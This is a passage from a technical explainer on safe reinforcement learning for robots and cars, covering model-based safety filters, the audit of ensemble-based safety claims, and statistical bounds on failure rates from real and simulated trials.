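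The robot then learns its task under this filter and collects new data, which the algorithm uses to retrain the model. As the certain set grows, the next filter can allow more. On a cart that had to reach a distant goal while balancing a pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten seeds. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods compared with it. Its rewards matched or exceeded those of the two safe methods, but the third, which had no safety mechanism, earned more.

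The paper also tests the assumption that the model is accurate where it appears certain. For the first five models of one run on the cart, it compared predictions with the true next states on two grids of 81 by 81 states, using 32 actions at each state. Every state and action in the certain set had an error below 0.01, and the accurate region was much larger than the certain set. This is more direct evidence than a low failure count, although it covers only one run and two slices of a four-dimensional state space. Even errors this small can add up over a rollout, and a run counted as a failure once the pole tilted more than 0.42 radians.

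The filter needs initial data to build its first certain set. The researchers collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot without safety constraints, and left failures during these steps out of the failure counts. At the race car's rate of 25,000 transitions in about ten minutes, collecting 4 million would take roughly 27 hours, during which the filter would offer no protection.

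## Stating the safety claim and testing it on the real system

Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem, so nobody can check a claim about a policy's safety if it leaves out its assumptions.

### Four claims and their premises

Designers use ensembles to support three different claims, and real trials support a fourth. For the race car, with its budget of 15, they could read:

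1. Given the recorded data, the prior and the noise model, the posterior probability that policy π has an expected cost of at most 15 is at least 95%.
2. Policy π has an expected cost of at most 15 under every function in the set F, and the method that built F produces a set containing the true dynamics at least 95% of the time.
3. In simulation, policy π had an estimated expected cost of at most 15 under each of these M networks.
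4. In 75 independent episodes under stated conditions, policy π never cost more than 15, so with 95% confidence at most 3.9% of episodes under those conditions cost more than that.

| Claim | Premises | Supporting evidence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | The prior and model class suit the car; the members behave like independent posterior samples; the policy was not fitted to the samples counted | Comparison with an accurate sampler; coverage tests; enough new samples | "95% of runs will be safe" |
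| Every model in F | F contains f*, or a model close to it with a margin for the gap; the worst case over F is correct | A justified limit on how sharply the dynamics vary; a proven upper bound on the worst-case cost | "Safe under all plausible dynamics", when F is five networks |
| M networks | Each simulated run keeps one network; there are enough runs | Average costs with standard errors; the saved networks | "Robust to model uncertainty" |
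| Measured violation rate | The policy is frozen; episodes are independent; conditions match those of deployment | A log of every episode, including abandoned ones | "The expected cost is within budget" |

The claim about M networks is the weakest, because it isn't about the real car. It is also the only one we can establish with ordinary training and simulation alone.

### Auditing a claim

Suppose a designer writes: "The policy is safe with 95% confidence because all five members satisfy the constraint." Each phrase needs checking.

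- "The policy" has to mean one frozen version. If the car keeps learning, tomorrow's policy is a different one.
- "Is safe" has to mean that the expected cost of an episode is at most 15, for stated starting positions and a stated floor. This allows an occasional heavy crash.
- "With 95% confidence" has no source in the evidence. Five safe posterior samples could still leave 45% of the posterior unsafe. If f* were exchangeable with the members, and the designer had not fitted the policy to them, the highest prediction would cover the real cost five times in six, or 83% of the time.
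- "Because all five members" assumes a link between the networks and the car. The designer has to argue either that the members are posterior samples or that they define a set containing f*. The optimiser also chose this policy for its low cost under these five networks, so their agreement is partly its own doing.
- "Satisfy the constraint" rests on estimates. If 100 simulated runs under one member have an average cost of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1, and that member's expected cost could easily be 16.

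Another premise, that the ensemble's uncertainty is accurate where this policy drives, is missing altogether. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much this can matter for a fixed model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image. They took 192 recorded transitions of a real arm and drew a calibration sample weighted towards small movements and a test sample weighted towards large ones. Prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90% covered only 55.0% of the test sample, although neither the model nor the arm had changed. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix of movements restored coverage to about 91%.

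This was a favourable case for reweighting because both samples came from the same recordings and differed in one known quantity. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary weights are hard to obtain in high-dimensional spaces.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is therefore: "Over 100 simulated runs per network, this version of the policy had an average cost of at most 14.5 under each of the five networks used to train it; we have not established how well they predict the car under this policy." Testing the frozen policy on 59 new networks would justify adding a percentage, but that percentage would describe only the networks that the training recipe produces. A percentage about the car requires either a defensible link between the networks and f* or runs of the car itself.

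### Counting violations on the real car

For a direct test, the designer freezes the policy, runs it on the car and counts the episodes that cost more than 15. The test uses only measured costs, so its result doesn't depend on what the ensemble members represent. The bound for safe posterior draws applies here too, with p now the share of real episodes that exceed the budget. If none of N independent episodes does, then at 95% confidence

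p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

or roughly 3/N. For 75 episodes the limit is 3.9%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends this calculation to any number of failures. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this bound over the common normal approximation, whose intervals can be too narrow. With no failures, the simplest normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero.

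GS and colleagues also count an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task, because otherwise a car that never moved would have no failures.

The bound applies only under the test conditions. In one simulated task, GS and colleagues ran a frozen policy for 10,000 episodes and found that 2.1% exceeded the cost budget. When they added noise to the policy's observations, up to 15.2% of episodes exceeded it.

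Shared conditions can also make episodes dependent. Suppose the floor is damp on one day in ten, and the car always exceeds its budget on a damp floor. If the car drives all 75 laps on one day, the test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, whereas one lap on each of 75 days would almost certainly reveal it.

The designer also has to choose the number of episodes in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes as long as the results look promising, but their bound doesn't allow for this. Suppose a designer accepts a policy if it has no failures in 45 episodes. If it has exactly one, the designer continues to 77 episodes and accepts the policy if it doesn't fail again. A policy with a failure rate of 5% would then pass 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

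### Episodes from a policy that is still learning

The race car's policy changed over the 75 episodes in which it learned, so they don't count as 75 trials of one policy. Even if no episode had exceeded the budget, they would at best limit the average violation rate over all the policies to 3.9%. The last policy would have had only one run, and one run without a violation is compatible with a violation rate of up to 95%.

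A new policy can also change how others behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who decides whether to cross by watching how the car drives. Data recorded under the old policy may then misrepresent how both the pedestrian and the car behave under the new one.

The designer can carry the guarantee over to the next policy by assuming a safe starting policy and known limits on how strongly the pedestrian can react. For example, if the planned change to the car's controls can move the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres, the car keeps an extra 0.2 metres away. Without such limits, the designer can freeze the policy after any update and recalibrate on new data, following the rule in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026).

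### Testing a limit on expected cost

The constraint J_c(π, f*) ≤ d limits expected cost, so counting the episodes that exceed the budget doesn't test it. Suppose the budget is 15 and an episode costs 5 in 99% of cases and 2,000 in the rest. The expected cost is about 25, which violates the constraint, but there is a 47% chance that 75 episodes all stay within budget. A policy can also satisfy the constraint even if some of its episodes cost more than 15.

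To bound the expected cost, the designer needs to know how much an episode can cost at most. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a classical theorem on this point, by which no method can give a finite confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution of unbounded costs. If every episode costs between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

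J_c(π, f*) ≤ average measured cost + C √(ln 20 / (2N)).

With C = 100 and 75 episodes, the second term is 14.1, so the average measured cost would have to be below 0.9 to establish a limit of 15. If the average were 5, the designer would need 150 episodes, and an average of 14 would require almost 15,000. Other bounds are tighter when costs vary little and there are many episodes, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops a new way to compute such bounds.

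GS and colleagues report both the violation rate and the average cost for the policy that exceeded the budget in 2.1% of episodes. The budget was 100 per episode, and the policy passed on its violation rate, which had an upper bound of 2.4%. But its average cost in the test was 29.3, with an upper bound of 44.3, which was above the cost limit of 25 used in training.

### The risk of testing

Every test run can cause the crash the designer wants to rule out. If the true violation rate is 1%, 299 episodes produce about three violations on average. Even a policy with a rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of at least one violation in that many episodes. Direct testing is impractical for rare harms. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without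 a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the average American driver.

They propose starting on a small scale and extending operation as the system accumulates experience without a mishap. They start with a prior probability that the system will never cause a mishap in its intended use, and make the most pessimistic assumption about the rest of the prior. If this probability is 82%, 75 episodes without a mishap justify 95% confidence that the next 75 will also have none. If it is 50%, the same 75 episodes justify that confidence for only the next 15.

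An ensemble could form part of the case for such a prior probability, but no formula turns five favourable predictions into 82%. The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent and equally likely to have a mishap. Slow laps are a sensible way to begin, but they don't count as evidence about full speed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that use experience from before a software change, if the designer can justify assumptions about how the change improved the system.

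Simulation may reduce the number of real runs needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies whether a few real trials and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval. In principle, a designer can run both from the same starting conditions and use the average difference to correct the simulated cost. The real trials then measure the simulator's error, so the designer doesn't have to assume it is small.

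### An ensemble of safety filters

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) combines an ensemble with a direct test. In the simulation, a car overtakes a slower one while another comes the other way. A simple controller drives forward without avoiding either of them, and a learned safe policy takes over when necessary. Five pairs of safe policies and value functions, trained from different random seeds, determine when it does. Each value function estimates how far from failure its own safe policy would keep the car, and a positive value means that the car stays safe.

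In the first stage, Tabbara and colleagues ran the safe policy from 10,000 states, each from a different trajectory, to measure how much each value function overestimated safety. They used conformal prediction to calculate a correction for each function, so that at most 6% of its corrected estimates should be too high. The simple controller drives the car as long as at least one of the five corrected estimates is positive. Otherwise the car follows the safe policy with the highest estimate.

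This is the reverse of planning for the worst member. It makes sense because the car needs only one safe policy that works, but correcting each estimate separately doesn't account for choosing the highest one. If each corrected estimate is too high 6% of the time, the highest of the five could be too high up to 30% of the time.

| Controller | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 23 |
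| Each of the five members | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11 |
| Ensemble, choosing a member at every step | 2 |
| Ensemble, keeping one member throughout a takeover | 3 |

The ensemble did better than the average member and largely avoided the damage from the one bad seed. It did not beat the best member, and with only 50 runs, the difference between two violations and one could be chance. Two violations in 50 runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 12%.

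The member with 11 violations also had the largest correction, so it handed over to its safe policy earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that handing over early put the safe policy in states that were rare in its training. They also acknowledge that the guarantee from the first stage may fail, because the corrected filter drives differently from the one that produced the calibration data.

Their second stage deals with this by freezing the complete controller and running it from new random starting states. They express the result as a Beta distribution for the probability of a safe run, whose 5th percentile is the Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence. This limit would be equally valid for a controller without an ensemble. All the runs were simulated, so the limit applies to the simulated road, and a real car would need its own trials.
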